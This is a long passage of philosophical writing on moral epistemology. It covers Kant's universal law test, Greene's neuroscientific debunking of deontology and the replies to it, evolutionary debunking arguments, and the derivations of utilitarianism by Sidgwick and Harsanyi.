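Most practical advice depends on what a person wants. A woman who is told to save for a comfortable old age can ignore the advice if she doesn't care about comfort. Kant called such advice a hypothetical imperative. A duty is categorical, which means that she cannot escape it by giving up some aim. Kant reasoned that a categorical principle cannot tell people to pursue wealth, pleasure or any other aim, since it would then bind only those who had that aim. He argued that once all such aims are removed, only the idea of a law remains, so the principle can only require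 people to act in a way that could be a law for everyone. In his formula, a person must act only on a maxim that she can at the same time will to become a universal law. A maxim is the principle behind an act, and it usually covers what the person will do, in what circumstances and for what purpose.

The last step of this derivation is the weakest. A utilitarian can also propose a law for everyone, that each person should produce as much well-being as possible, and the idea of a law doesn't by itself rule this out. Kant would answer that such a law depends on a desire for happiness, but utilitarians don't have to accept that.

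So far Kant had worked out only what a categorical imperative would require if there were one. To show that people are subject to it, he argued that nobody can deliberate without assuming that she is free, and that a free will follows a law it gives itself rather than one its desires impose. He admitted that he couldn't explain how reason alone can move anyone to act. Three years later, in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, he stopped trying to derive the moral law from freedom and called people's awareness of it a "fact of reason". A critic could say that this is a strong conviction for which Kant had no further reasons to give.

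### The lying promise

Kant's best-known example is a man who needs money and knows he will never be able to repay it. He also knows that nobody will lend to him unless he promises to. The test has four steps:

1. *State the maxim.* When I need money, I will borrow it and promise to repay it, although I know I never will.
2. *Make it a law.* Imagine that everyone who needs money does this, as regularly as if it were a law of nature.
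3. *Try to act on the maxim in that world.* Lenders there would laugh at a promise to repay, so the man could not get money by making one.
4. *Compare.* He cannot will both his own plan and the law, because the law would make the plan impossible. The maxim fails, and he has a duty not to make the promise.

Kant argues that the borrower's plan could not work in a world without promises, because it relies on most people keeping a rule that the borrower intends to break. Even someone who would enjoy living in such a world would have to admit this, so the argument does not depend on that world being unhappy.

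Kant thought other maxims fail in a different way. A man who is doing well might decide never to help anybody. A world in which nobody helps anybody could exist, but Kant argued that the man cannot will it, because he is bound to need help himself. This argument gives less support to the claim that the test uses reason alone, because it depends on what people will want, and a very tough or very lucky man might be willing to risk going without help.

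### How the description of a maxim changes the verdict

In a 1797 essay, Kant held that it would be wrong for a householder to lie to a murderer who comes to the door and asks whether her friend, whom he wants to kill, is in the house. If her maxim is to lie whenever a lie will get her what she wants, it fails because nobody would believe anybody if everyone acted on it.

But her maxim might be to lie to people who intend murder in order to protect their victims. This seems to fail too, since murderers would learn not to trust the answers. Christine Korsgaard, a leading Kantian, pointed out that the murderer does not announce what he intends. He thinks the householder takes him for an ordinary caller, so he expects the truth even in a world where everyone lies to known murderers. The lie would therefore still work, and the maxim passes. So the test permits or forbids the same lie depending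 on how the householder's maxim is described.

The dishonest borrower can try the same thing by describing his maxim as making a false promise to his cousin Otto, on the first Tuesday in March, to get money for a new roof. If everyone in exactly that position did so, people would still trust promises. Kantians reply that this is not his maxim, because a maxim has to be the principle he really acts on. By the test for responsiveness to reasons, the name and the day play no part in his decision, since he would also have lied to a different cousin on a Wednesday.

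This deals with the borrower but not with the householder. The householder knows that she is protecting a friend, deceiving a murderer and telling a lie. Kant gave no rule for deciding which of these descriptions belongs in her maxim, so someone who already approves of the lie can choose one that permits it.

At the end of the first part of the *Groundwork*, Kant warned that people's needs and wishes lead them to argue against the strict laws of duty, cast doubt on them, and adapt them to what they want. He called this *vernünfteln*, which some translators render as "rationalize". He also held that even the most careful self-examination cannot show that an apparently dutiful act had no selfish motive. He observed that people who break a duty do not usually want everyone else to break it, but make an exception for themselves, often just this once. He thought philosophy could help by stating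 the principle of duty so clearly that people would find it harder to bend.

All these warnings concern people who argue themselves out of a duty. Greene's charge is that Kant argued himself into several.

### Greene's debunking argument

*The Secret Joke of Kant's Soul* (Greene, 2008) takes its title from Nietzsche's joke that Kant had written against the scholars in support of popular prejudice. Greene's first example is a passage in which Kant wrote that everyone who thinks of masturbation sees at once that it violates a duty to oneself, but that it is "not so easy to produce a rational demonstration" of this. Kant then suggested that the proof must be that a man who masturbates uses himself merely as a means to satisfy an animal drive. This argument relies on another version of the categorical imperative, which forbids treating any person, including oneself, merely as a means.

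The passage resembles the dumbfounding interviews, except that Kant eventually found a reason. It is a poor one, because a man who eats a sweet also uses his body for pleasure, and Kant did not think that such a man throws away his personality. Greene notes that Kant also condemned incest, bestiality and almost every other kind of sexual experimentation.

One bad argument doesn't discredit a whole theory, so Greene makes a more general case against deontology:

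1. *Two kinds of judgment.* A judgment is characteristically deontological if deontologists can justify it easily and consequentialists cannot, such as condemning the push in Footbridge. Approving of the diversion in Switch is characteristically consequentialist. It doesn't matter whether the person making the judgment has a theory.
2. *Two kinds of process.* Quick emotional responses usually produce the deontological judgments, and slower, more controlled reasoning produces the consequentialist ones. Psychologists call this the dual-process theory of moral judgment.
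3. *Confabulation.* People who do not know why they did something tend to make up a sensible reason and believe it.
4. *The best explanation.* Deontological theories agree closely with these emotional responses, although their defenders say that they rest on reason. The best explanation is that the theories are rationalisations of the emotions.
5. *Irrelevant causes.* The emotions respond to features that have no moral importance, such as whether a killing is "up close and personal".
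6. *Conclusion.* Distinctively deontological intuitions are therefore unlikely to track moral truth, and theories that depend on them lose their support.

Greene supports the claim about confabulation with the case of a patient whose surgeons had cut the connection between the two halves of his brain. Experimenters showed a snow scene to the right half, which controls the left hand. They showed the left half, which produces speech, only a chicken claw. The patient pointed with his left hand to a picture of a shovel. When the experimenters asked him about the shovel, he said that you need one to clean out a chicken shed.

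Greene illustrates how emotion leads to rationalisation with a friend called Alice, who explains her opinions of the men she dates by mentioning their wit, kindness or self-absorption. After scores of dates, she has liked every man who was at least six foot four and none who was shorter. This pattern is enough to suspect that her opinions depend on height, even without examining what she says about wit. Greene thinks the same of philosophers' complicated theories of rights, which condemn the push and permit the diversion, when the push is also the one that feels terrible. He suggests that the idea of a right is a natural way to put such a feeling into words, because the feeling is like an alarm that leaves no room for negotiation.

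Greene thinks that consequentialist judgments involve feeling too, but a milder kind that works more like a currency because people can weigh it against other concerns. He says that consequentialist principles are not true, but are the best available standard for public decisions.

Greene also admits that Kant's verdict on the murderer at the door does not fit the pattern, and he praises Kant for sticking to his theory there. This exception is more serious than Greene suggests. If Kant's reasoning had only served his feelings, we would expect him to have found a way to justify lying to save the friend, as his followers did. Greene could say that Kant felt even more strongly about lying, but he would need evidence of that besides the verdict.

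### The scans and response times as first reported

Greene and four colleagues published the first brain-imaging evidence in 2001. In each of two experiments, nine people in a scanner answered about 55 to 60 questions, some about moral dilemmas and some about everyday choices. The researchers called a dilemma "personal" if the act would seriously injure a particular person or group and did not merely redirect an existing threat. They classed Footbridge as personal and Switch as impersonal.

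Personal dilemmas produced more activity in regions that researchers associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the posterior cingulate. Impersonal ones produced more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the parietal lobe, which people use for working memory and abstract reasoning. The response times seemed consistent with this pattern. People took 6.8 seconds on average to call a personal violation appropriate and 5.0 seconds to call one inappropriate, but there was no such gap for impersonal dilemmas. The researchers concluded that people who approved needed extra time to override an emotional response.

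A larger study in 2004 compared hard personal dilemmas with easy ones. In one hard dilemma, villagers are hiding from soldiers who will kill them all if they hear a baby cry, and the baby's parent must decide whether to smother it. In an easy one, a teenage girl considers killing her unwanted newborn, an act that everyone in the study quickly condemned. Hard dilemmas produced more activity in a region that researchers associated with conflict between responses. Regions associated with reasoning were more active when people approved of acts such as smothering the baby than when they disapproved.

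Greene also used evidence about charity and punishment. Deborah Small and George Loewenstein gave some people ten dollars and let them share it with an anonymous person who had lost the same amount. People who had already drawn the recipient's number gave 60% more than those who would draw it after deciding, although the number told them nothing about the recipient. Jonathan Baron and Ilana Ritov asked whether a vaccine maker should pay a fine after a child's death. Most people wanted the same fine whether it would lead to a safer vaccine or make the company abandon a useful one. Daniel Kahneman and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation (.98) between average ratings of how outrageous a company's conduct was and the average punishment. Kant thought that wrongdoers deserve punishment even when it does no good, and Greene suspects that such theories express anger in philosophical language.

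### How well the evidence has held up

Berker (2009) explains in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience* that the difference in response times came from averaging real dilemmas together with questions that hardly anyone finds difficult. In one, an architect considers pushing an unpleasant boss off a building. In another, a man considers hiring someone to rape his wife so that she will appreciate his comfort afterwards. Nearly everyone quickly judged these actions inappropriate, which lowered the average time for that answer. Greene's team later acknowledged that there was no reliable difference without such cases, and a 2009 reanalysis by Jonathan McGuire and colleagues also contradicted the original prediction.

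The scans have a similar problem. When Guy Kahane and Nicholas Shackel asked five moral philosophers to classify the dilemmas, a majority found a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option in only 5 of 19 personal dilemmas and 10 of 22 impersonal ones. So the scans mostly did not compare the two kinds of judgment in Greene's argument. Berker also points out that activity in the posterior cingulate, one of the "emotional" regions, was associated with consequentialist answers to personal dilemmas. Greene has since conceded that the original definition of "personal" doesn't work.

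Quinlan and Cohen (2025), in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, criticise the method behind this line of research. Experimenters usually infer how a person reasoned from the answer she gave. According to Quinlan and Cohen, this makes sense only if people reason only in the ways the theory describes, each way always leads to the same answer, and nobody makes a mistake. If half the participants would divert the trolley, a researcher might conclude that half reasoned as utilitarians and half as deontologists. But they might all have guessed, or they might all have tried to count lives and half of them got it wrong. The experiment can't test the theory, because it assumes the theory in order to classify the answers.

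This is a strong objection to studies that rely only on such classifications, but a weaker one to studies that change how people think and then observe the effect. Researchers still have to interpret that effect. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports three experiments of this kind by Nyx Ng, Dillon Luke and Bertram Gawronski, with 165, 249 and 503 participants. The researchers asked some people to think about reasons for their answers to 48 dilemmas and others to rely on their intuitions. The dilemmas varied in whether the benefits of an act outweighed its costs and whether a moral norm forbade the act or called for it. This let the researchers estimate separately how far people's answers followed consequences, norms, and a general preference for acting or not acting.

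Thinking about reasons strengthened the influence of norms on people's judgments in all three experiments, but increased the influence of consequences in only one. People who thought carefully about their intuitions, but not about reasons, showed no such increase, so the effect did not come simply from thinking more. If emotion alone produced deontological judgments, thinking about reasons should have weakened the influence of norms.

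However, Quinlan and Cohen argue that the CNI model, the statistical model behind this result, relies on the same kind of assumptions as the older studies. Anyone who rejects the scans because of those assumptions has the same reason to be cautious here. Another possible explanation is that people who have to give reasons turn to norms because "you shouldn't lie" is easy to say and sounds respectable, in which case they could be rationalising. Still, the experiments show that Greene's simplest picture, in which reasoning leads away from norms, is wrong or at least incomplete.

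### Replies to Greene

Berker's main objection would apply even if the evidence were perfect. If deontological intuitions do respond to whether a killing is up close and personal, we still need the premise that this feature is morally irrelevant before we can conclude that we should distrust them. Brain scans can't establish that premise, and once we have it, we no longer need the scans. Relying on an irrelevant feature would be just as bad if the intuition came from calm reasoning, and responding to a relevant feature would be no worse if the response were emotional.

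Deontologists can likewise say that consequentialist judgments overlook something relevant, such as the fact that the people whose well-being we are adding up are separate people. The old disagreement about what matters would then continue. Berker allows that brain research could give philosophers hints. If a brain region is known to distinguish intentional from unintentional acts, and it is active when people judge Footbridge, philosophers might look for a principle about intention, but they would still have to decide whether intention matters.

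Heinzelmann (2018), in *Deontology Defended*, questions Greene's contrast between deontological and consequentialist judgments. Greene concedes that consequentialist judgments involve some feeling, and Heinzelmann argues that the evidence fits at least as well with a rival theory in which emotion determines all moral judgments. This defends deontology only against the charge that it is worse than utilitarianism. If the rival theory is correct, both Kant and the utilitarians who credit their judgments to reason were mistaken about where moral judgments come from.

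In 2014 Greene revised his argument, comparing the mind to a camera with automatic settings and a manual mode. He argued that automatic responses work well when people, their culture or their ancestors have learned from experience with similar problems, but that it would take a "cognitive miracle" for them to be reliable on unfamiliar ones. For unfamiliar problems, he argued, people should use the manual mode, which he thinks favours consequentialism. He also accepted that reactions to Footbridge depend partly on whether the victim's death is a means or a side effect, as defenders of double effect had been saying. The comparison with Alice, who was mistaken about what influenced her, therefore no longer fits deontologists. Greene now accuses them instead of fitting their principles to their intuitions. Part of his evidence was Schwitzgebel and Cushman's first result about double effect, which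 their second experiment did not replicate.

Lott (2016), in *Moral Implications from Cognitive (Neuro)Science?*, replies that philosophers have given reasons for double effect that do more than summarise intuitions. Warren Quinn, for example, argued that harming someone as a means treats that person as material for one's own plans, which conflicts with an ideal of people living together as equals. If this justification is good, it doesn't matter that automatic responses also favour the principle, and if there is no good justification, people have reason to doubt double effect even without psychological evidence.

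Lott separates two questions that Greene tends to treat as one, but the argument is hasty. Philosophers rarely agree that a justification simply succeeds or fails, and Quinn's ideal may appeal mainly to people who already hate the push. If so, evidence about the source of that appeal could affect how much confidence the ideal deserves. Lott fairly replies that no experiment has shown that automatic responses produce ideals such as Quinn's, but none has ruled this out.

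Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, asks what follows if Greene's argument works. Every debunking argument has a causal premise about what produced a belief and an epistemic premise that this cause does not track the truth. Greene and Peter Singer think that people evolved to feel alarm at close-range violence, and that evolution favours survival, not moral truth. But evolution also explains why people care about others at all. Singer replies that evolution favours care for relatives and for those who return favours, but does not explain the impartial concern for everyone that utilitarians want.

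Kahane answers by describing a man who spends his days counting the blades of grass in his garden. Someone tells him that his garden is nothing special and that he ought to count all the grass in the world. But if counting some of the grass is pointless, so is counting all of it. Likewise, if we should distrust our concern for our families because evolution produced it, extending it to everyone does not make it trustworthy. Utilitarians also need a view about what makes a life go well, and few beliefs have a more obvious evolutionary explanation than the belief that pain is bad.

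### Street's dilemma for moral realism

Sharon Street used the same kind of reasoning to reach a more general conclusion. In *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (2006), she argued against realism, the view that some things are good or bad regardless of anyone's attitude to them. She began by claiming that natural selection has greatly influenced what people value. Creatures that cared about their survival and their children left more descendants than those that did not. Charles Darwin had already suggested that if humans lived like hive bees, unmarried females would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers.

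Street then asked realists how these evolutionary pressures relate to the moral truths they believe in. If there is no relation, it would be an extraordinary coincidence if evolution had led people to the truth. She compared this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides decide the course. If there is one, the realist presumably has to say that our ancestors survived because they could detect moral truths. Street thought this was poor science, since biologists can explain why parents care for their children without assuming that parents really ought to.

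She thought it implausible that all moral judgments are unjustified, and that realists should give up realism instead. If value depends on people's attitudes, there is no independent truth for evolution to have missed. As Kahane notes, this is also a problem for Greene and Singer, because their argument has no force against a deontologist who isn't a realist.

Street's argument depends on a large empirical claim. Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, argues that the details of how moral judgments evolved matter to the argument, although some philosophers have treated them as unimportant. Moral views differ widely between cultures and periods, so evolution cannot be the whole explanation. A realist could say that people have sometimes changed their views because they recognised a good reason. According to *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017),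 leaving this out would make an explanation as incomplete as an account of a competent mathematician's beliefs that didn't mention mathematical reasons. That is true if there are moral truths to recognise, which is the point in dispute.

Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer answered Street in *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason* (2012). They accepted that her argument undermines many moral intuitions, but denied that it undermines all of them. Reasoning helped our ancestors survive, and people can now use it for things unrelated to survival, such as advanced mathematics. They argued that reason also allows people to see that one person's good matters no more than another's, which is one of Henry Sidgwick's axioms. Evolution would not have favoured this belief directly, since people who gave strangers' children as much as their own would have left fewer descendants,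 yet careful thinkers in several traditions have reached it. Belief in self-interest, by contrast, is what evolution would produce, so de Lazari-Radek and Singer thought it deserved less trust.

This is a better answer than saying that utilitarians are rational and deontologists are emotional, but Kahane's points about extending partial concern and about pain still need a reply. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could say that people know from experience that pain is bad, but then at least one belief with an obvious evolutionary explanation is trustworthy. Kant could also use their defence. Refusing to lie to a murderer and checking whether one's maxim could be a universal law both seem unlikely to have helped anyone pass on their genes, so if the lack of an evolutionary advantage counts in favour of impartial concern, it also counts in favour of the universal law test.

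### May's dilemma for debunkers

Joshua May thinks the sceptics have misread the psychology. In *Précis of Regard for Reason in the Moral Mind* (2019), he argues that people often reason about morality without noticing. A viewer who sees two sad, angry people in separate rooms of one house at the start of a film understands that they are a couple who have just quarrelled. She has inferred this without consciously going through the steps. May thinks moral intuitions work in much the same way. They respond to how much harm an act does, whether the person meant it, and whether the harm was a means or a side effect. An analysis of over 100 studies with more than 24,000 participants found that this last distinction has a real but small effect.

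Emotions matter on this account mainly because they direct attention. Someone who watches a video about refugees may feel compassion, notice suffering she had overlooked, and conclude that her country should admit them. Surprise at a mathematical result can also make a person look again, but that doesn't make mathematics a matter of feeling. May also notes that feelings often follow moral beliefs. For example, people who give up meat for moral reasons tend to become disgusted by it.

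These claims create a dilemma for anyone who wants to debunk a large part of morality. They have to find an influence on moral judgment that is both irrelevant and strong, which May thinks is hard. A bad smell in the room is irrelevant to whether incest is wrong, but reviews of the experiments found that such things have a tiny effect on moral judgments, if any. This also weakens a study Greene cited, in which people at a filthy desk judged some acts more harshly. Disgust at a corrupt politician may have a strong influence, but it responds to the corruption, which is relevant. Reading order is irrelevant, but May says it leaves the great majority of moral judgments unchanged. The same problem arises for Greene's case against deontology. The use of muscular force is irrelevant but does not explain the judgments by itself. The way the agent is involved in the harm explains more, but it is irrelevant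 only if utilitarians are right.

I think May's dilemma works well against Greene but less well against Street. May says that evolution influences moral judgments through values such as altruism and justice, and that these values are morally relevant. Street asks how realists can know that these values are morally relevant. May replies that debunkers also need some moral assumptions to call an influence irrelevant, so they cannot ask everyone else to give up all their moral assumptions. However, Street asks people to give up only the claim that their values are true independently of anyone's attitudes, not the values themselves. May takes no position on that claim.

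The dilemma also allows narrower debunking arguments. If research showed that people think they owe nothing to refugees abroad mainly because the refugees are far away, and these people agreed that distance doesn't matter, they would have to reconsider that belief. Such an argument can succeed because it relies on a premise they already accept.

### Whether a suspect origin discredits an argument

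Kahane mentions a theory that Karl Marx's ideas about alienation came from a painful skin disease that causes self-loathing. Even if this theory were true, it would not refute Marx's ideas. The disease might have led him to look for reasons to support them, and if he found good reasons and believed the ideas because of them, his belief was justified in the end. Kahane calls this post hoc justification. It becomes rationalisation if the bias that produced the belief also makes bad reasons look good.

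So it matters whether someone without the original feeling could accept the argument. Kant's argument about masturbation depends entirely on the premise that a man who gives himself pleasure is misusing a person, and a reader who feels no disgust has little reason to believe that. His argument about the lying promise is much easier to accept without the feeling, because someone with no feelings about lying can still work out that the borrower's plan would fail if everyone adopted it.

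She can't work out in this way why she should care. She might accept that the borrower depends on other people's honesty and still ask what is wrong with that. Kant's answer depends on his difficult claims about freedom, and many readers probably accept it because they already feel that cheating is unfair. To debunk that part of the theory, Greene would have to show that this sense of unfairness is also unreliable, and experiments about pushing people off bridges don't test it.

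A suspect origin is therefore a reason to check an argument more carefully, preferably with help from people who dislike its conclusion, but not to dismiss it unexamined. It can also reduce our confidence when the argument is inconclusive, as Kant's is, and we can't tell how much of its appeal comes from the conclusion. The same caution applies to Kant's followers, who looked for a mistake in his treatment of the murderer at the door because they could not accept that lying to the murderer is wrong. Korsgaard may well have found such a mistake, but she needs an argument for her description of the maxim that would convince someone who didn't already want the lie to be permissible.

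## Utilitarianism derived from axioms by Sidgwick and Harsanyi

Kant's derivation was weakest at the step from the idea of a law to any particular law. The utilitarian principle is easier to state, and two utilitarians tried to derive it from explicit premises. Henry Sidgwick, a Cambridge philosopher, looked for self-evident truths about what people ought to aim at. The economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about choices under risk. Both arguments are clearer than Kant's, so a reader who rejects the conclusion should be able to say which premise is wrong.

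### Sidgwick's conditions for a self-evident principle

Sidgwick, in *Methods of Ethics* (1874), thought a philosopher's job was to tell people what they ought to think about morality, rather than what they do think. He began with the rules most people accept, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, and asked whether any of them is self-evident, so that a person who understands it can see that it is true without inferring it from something else. Sidgwick set four conditions for this:

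1. *Clear terms.* The words in the principle must have a precise meaning.
2. *Careful reflection.* The principle must still seem evident after a person has thought it over. Sidgwick warned that any strong feeling tends to pass for an intuition, and so does an opinion that people have heard often enough.
3. *Consistency.* Principles that seem self-evident must not conflict. If two of them do, at least one needs correcting.
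4. *Agreement.* If someone else denies the principle, and there is no more reason to suspect a mistake in that person's mind than in one's own, one can't be certain of it.

Sidgwick illustrated the need for reflection with etiquette. People often see at a glance what is polite, just as they see what is right, and they admit only on reflection that custom is the final authority on politeness. He suspected that everyone's moral code contains rules of this kind. But reflection is the condition people are least able to check for themselves. The Swedish participants who defended swapped answers thought they were explaining their own views, and Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that telling philosophers to reflect did not make them less affected by the order of the cases. Other people can at least help check for clarity, consistency and agreement.

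Sidgwick concluded that ordinary moral rules fail the test. Nearly everyone agrees that people should keep their promises, but only while the rule stays vague. People disagree about whether a promise binds someone who made it because of a lie, or whether it still binds her if keeping it would now hurt the person she wanted to help. Once the rule is precise enough to settle such cases, not everyone accepts it.

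W. D. Ross had a good reply to this in 1930. He held that a promise always counts in favour of doing what one promised, though other duties can outweigh it. This principle is fairly clear and few people deny it. It doesn't settle hard cases, but Sidgwick admitted that the principles he accepted were too abstract to settle particular duties.

### From the axioms to utilitarianism

Sidgwick found three principles that he thought passed. His axiom of justice is that it cannot be right for one person to treat another in a way that would be wrong if their places were reversed, unless they or their circumstances differ in a relevant way. A driver who blocks his neighbour's gate, and complains when she blocks his, has to find such a difference. The axiom doesn't specify which differences are relevant, so it mainly puts the burden of proof on him.

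According to the axiom of prudence, when a good comes in a person's life does not matter in itself. A person should therefore not prefer a smaller good now to a greater one later, after allowing for the chance that the later one never comes. Sidgwick worded the axiom carefully because he had warned against "sham-axioms", which seem certain only because they are tautologies. For example, "one ought to aim at one's own good" is empty if "good" just means "what one ought to aim at". The axiom of prudence is not a tautology, because someone could deny that the future matters as much as the present.

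Sidgwick derived the axiom of benevolence from the claims that, from the point of view of the universe, no individual's good matters more than anyone else's, and that a rational being ought to aim at good in general, not only at some part of it. It follows that each person ought to care about anyone else's good as much as her own, unless the other person's good is smaller or she is less able to bring it about.

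This is close to utilitarianism, but two steps remain. As Sidgwick noted, the argument so far shows only that benevolence is one axiom, and someone who also believes in independent duties of truthfulness or justice can accept it. He therefore had to show that those duties depend on benevolence. He argued that the ordinary rules are vague and sometimes conflict, and that people already settle such conflicts by looking at the consequences. For example, someone who has promised to meet a friend and finds an injured cyclist on the way will probably think about how much the cyclist needs her and how much her friend will mind waiting.

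The other step is from good to happiness. John Stuart Mill had argued that people desire only happiness, that each person's happiness is a good to that person, and that the general happiness is therefore a good to everyone taken together. Sidgwick found a gap in this argument. Ann can desire her happiness and Ben his without either of them desiring the happiness of both. He thought that only the axiom of benevolence could fill this gap. He also denied that people desire only happiness, so he had to argue less directly that it is the only ultimate good. He claimed that, on reflection, people value things such as knowledge and beauty only so far as they make somebody's life happier.

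Scholars disagree about how Sidgwick justified utilitarianism. According to *Henry Sidgwick's Moral Epistemology* (Skelton, 2010), John Rawls thought Sidgwick defended it by showing that it fits and explains ordinary morality better than its rivals do, while Peter Singer thinks he relied on the self-evident axioms. The difference matters for the charge of rationalisation. If the theory's support comes from its fit with ordinary judgments, that support can be no more reliable than the judgments themselves. If it comes from the axioms, a reader who doesn't find them self-evident has been given little reason to accept the theory.

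### The egoist who cannot be refuted

An egoist thinks he ought to pursue his own greatest happiness, whatever happens to others. Sidgwick found that he could argue with an egoist only if the egoist claimed that his happiness is good from the point of view of the universe, perhaps because nature designed him to seek it. Sidgwick could then answer that another person's equal happiness must be just as good from that point of view. But an egoist who says only that his own happiness is the ultimate end *for him* has made no claim about the universe, so Sidgwick has no premise to argue from.

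Sidgwick could still ask the egoist why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year. If Hume was right that the self is only a series of feelings, it is not obvious why one part of the series should care about another. This is awkward for an egoist who plans for his old age, but he could respond by caring only about the present, which would take him no closer to benevolence.

Sidgwick took the egoist's position seriously. In his final chapter, he wrote that the distinction between one person and another is real and fundamental, and that he couldn't see how to prove that it should make no difference to a person's ultimate aim. He also thought it irrational to sacrifice one's own happiness to any other end. To make morality fully rational, he therefore had to show that duty and self-interest never conflict. Sympathy, reputation and the law often align them, but not always.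 A God who rewards virtue would ensure that they always coincide, but Sidgwick couldn't prove that one exists. He was left with two principles that he found compelling but that may require opposite acts. By his own condition of consistency, at least one of them needs correcting.

G. E. Moore called Sidgwick's view of egoism absurd in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903). Moore asked what it could mean for an egoist's happiness to be the ultimate rational end "for him". He argued that if the egoist's happiness is good, then it is simply good, and everyone has a reason to promote it. This is a strong reply to anyone who shares Moore's view that all reasons depend on what is good, but the egoist doesn't share it. The egoist thinks some reasons belong to one person only, much as many parents think they have reasons to help their own children that strangers don't have.

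### Harsanyi's theorem

Sidgwick treated the goods of different people as parts of a whole, but he gave no separate argument for adding them up. Neither did earlier utilitarians. Greaves points out in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum the good and bad effects on each person and take the balance, without explaining why they should use a sum rather than, for example, a rule that gives extra weight to the worst off. Harsanyi (1955) tried to supply this argument in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*.

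His theorem has three premises about prospects, which are outcomes or gambles between outcomes:

1. *Individual rationality.* Each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility. She can compare any two prospects, and if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. In that case, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good for her as B. And if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B when the other 70% is the same.
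2. *Social rationality.* The ranking of prospects as better or worse for society satisfies the same axioms.
3. *Pareto indifference.* If everyone is indifferent between two prospects, so is society.

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that anyone who satisfies these axioms chooses as if she gave each outcome a number, its utility, and preferred the gamble with the highest average utility, weighted by probability. Harsanyi proved that if all three premises hold, the utility of an outcome for society is a weighted sum of its utilities for individuals (plus a constant that doesn't affect the ranking). The weights could be zero or negative unless we adopt the stronger premise that society prefers a prospect whenever somebody prefers it and nobody prefers the alternative.

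Suppose a council can build a swimming pool, a library, a centre with a small pool and a small library, or nothing. Ann cares only about swimming and Ben only about books. We can give Ann a utility of 0 for nothing and 1 for the pool. If she is indifferent between the centre and a 60% chance of the pool with a 40% chance of nothing, the centre has a utility of 0.6 for her. On Ben's own scale, where nothing is 0 and the library is 1, the centre has a utility of 0.7.

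Now compare two gambles. One is a coin toss between the centre and nothing, which is worth 0.3 to Ann and 0.35 to Ben. The other has a 30% chance of the pool, a 35% chance of the library and a 35% chance of nothing. This is also worth 0.3 to Ann and 0.35 to Ben, so both are indifferent between the gambles, and by the third premise society must be too. Because society also follows expected utility, and we can set the social value of nothing at 0, half the social value of the centre must equal 0.3 times that of the pool plus 0.35 times that of the library. Doubling both sides gives:

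*Value of the centre = 0.6 × value of the pool + 0.7 × value of the library*

This is a weighted sum of Ann's and Ben's utilities. The weights are the social values of the pool and the library, and the theorem doesn't determine them. The table shows why this matters.

| | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Sum with equal weights | Sum if Ann's weight is 3 and Ben's is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
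| Pool | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Library | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Centre | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 | 2.5 |

With equal weights, the council should build the centre, but if Ann's weight is three times Ben's, it should build the pool. The principle that everyone counts equally doesn't settle which weights to use, because we set the two scales separately. Ann may love swimming far more than Ben loves books, in which case giving her three times his weight might count them equally. Greaves accepts that the theorem therefore supports at most a weighted form of utilitarianism.

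Harsanyi thought a second argument settled how much weight each person's utility should get. A person who judges impartially should choose as if she had an equal chance of being anyone in society. She would then maximise the average of everyone's utilities. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism*, a popular account, quotes his remark that this needs no additional ethical postulates. But the impartial judge still has to compare being Ann with a pool to being Ben with a library.

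Ng, in *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends comparing utility between people with an idea from the economist Francis Edgeworth, whose common unit was the smallest increase in happiness that a person can notice. This would measure everyone's happiness in the same unit, but counting these units equally is a moral decision. Someone who notices finer differences in her own happiness would have more units between misery and bliss, and it isn't obvious that her happiness should count for more.

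Even with the weights settled, the theorem only ranks prospects. A deontologist can agree that it is better for five people to survive than one and still refuse to push one person off a bridge to save the five. Utilitarianism also holds that people ought always to bring about the best available prospect, and the theorem does not support that claim.

### One kidney and two patients

Peter Diamond, another economist, objected in 1967 to the premise that society's ranking should satisfy the axioms of expected utility. Suppose a hospital has one kidney and two patients who need it equally. Whoever gets it has a utility of 1, and the other has 0. The sum is 1 whichever patient the doctor chooses, so the expected sum is also 1 if she tosses a coin. By this measure the three choices are equally good, but many people think the toss is fairer because it gives both patients a chance.

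Diamond rejects the axiom that replacing one part of a gamble with something equally good leaves the gamble equally good. The axiom implies that if it is equally good for either patient to get the kidney, tossing a coin between them can't be better than giving it to one of them outright. This is reasonable when one person is choosing for herself, since if Ann likes tea and coffee equally, she gains nothing by tossing a coin. But a coin toss between two patients gives each of them a chance of the kidney, and this kind of fairness doesn't arise when only Ann is affected.

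Tossing coins stops doctors from favouring their friends, which gives a utilitarian a reason to support the policy in real hospitals. But the toss still seems fairer even if the doctor has no favourites. A utilitarian can better defend the axiom by describing the outcomes more fully. "The patient on the left gets the kidney after a fair toss" is a different outcome from "the patient on the left gets the kidney because the doctor picked her". If being treated fairly is part of a person's good, these outcomes can differ in utility, so preferring the toss is consistent with the axiom. However, if we can always save the axiom by redescribing the outcomes, it rules out very little. We have also used a judgment about fairness to decide which outcomes to distinguish.

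Pareto indifference leads to a similar problem. Suppose a drug is certain to give each patient a utility of 0.5. Each of them is indifferent between the drug and an even chance of the kidney, so society must be indifferent too, and the drug also scores 1. Someone who cares about equality will prefer the drug, because it leaves both patients equally well off. Greaves reports other doubts about this kind of premise. For example, people's indifference may rest on false beliefs about the odds, in which case there is no reason for a social ranking to reflect it.

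None of this shows a mistake in the proof. Harsanyi's premises seem harmless when stated in general terms, but the kidney case makes clear what they exclude. The theorem proves that a person can't accept all the premises and also prefer the toss, at least as long as she describes the outcomes this simply. It doesn't show whether she should give up a premise or the preference.

### Whether the theorem is about well-being

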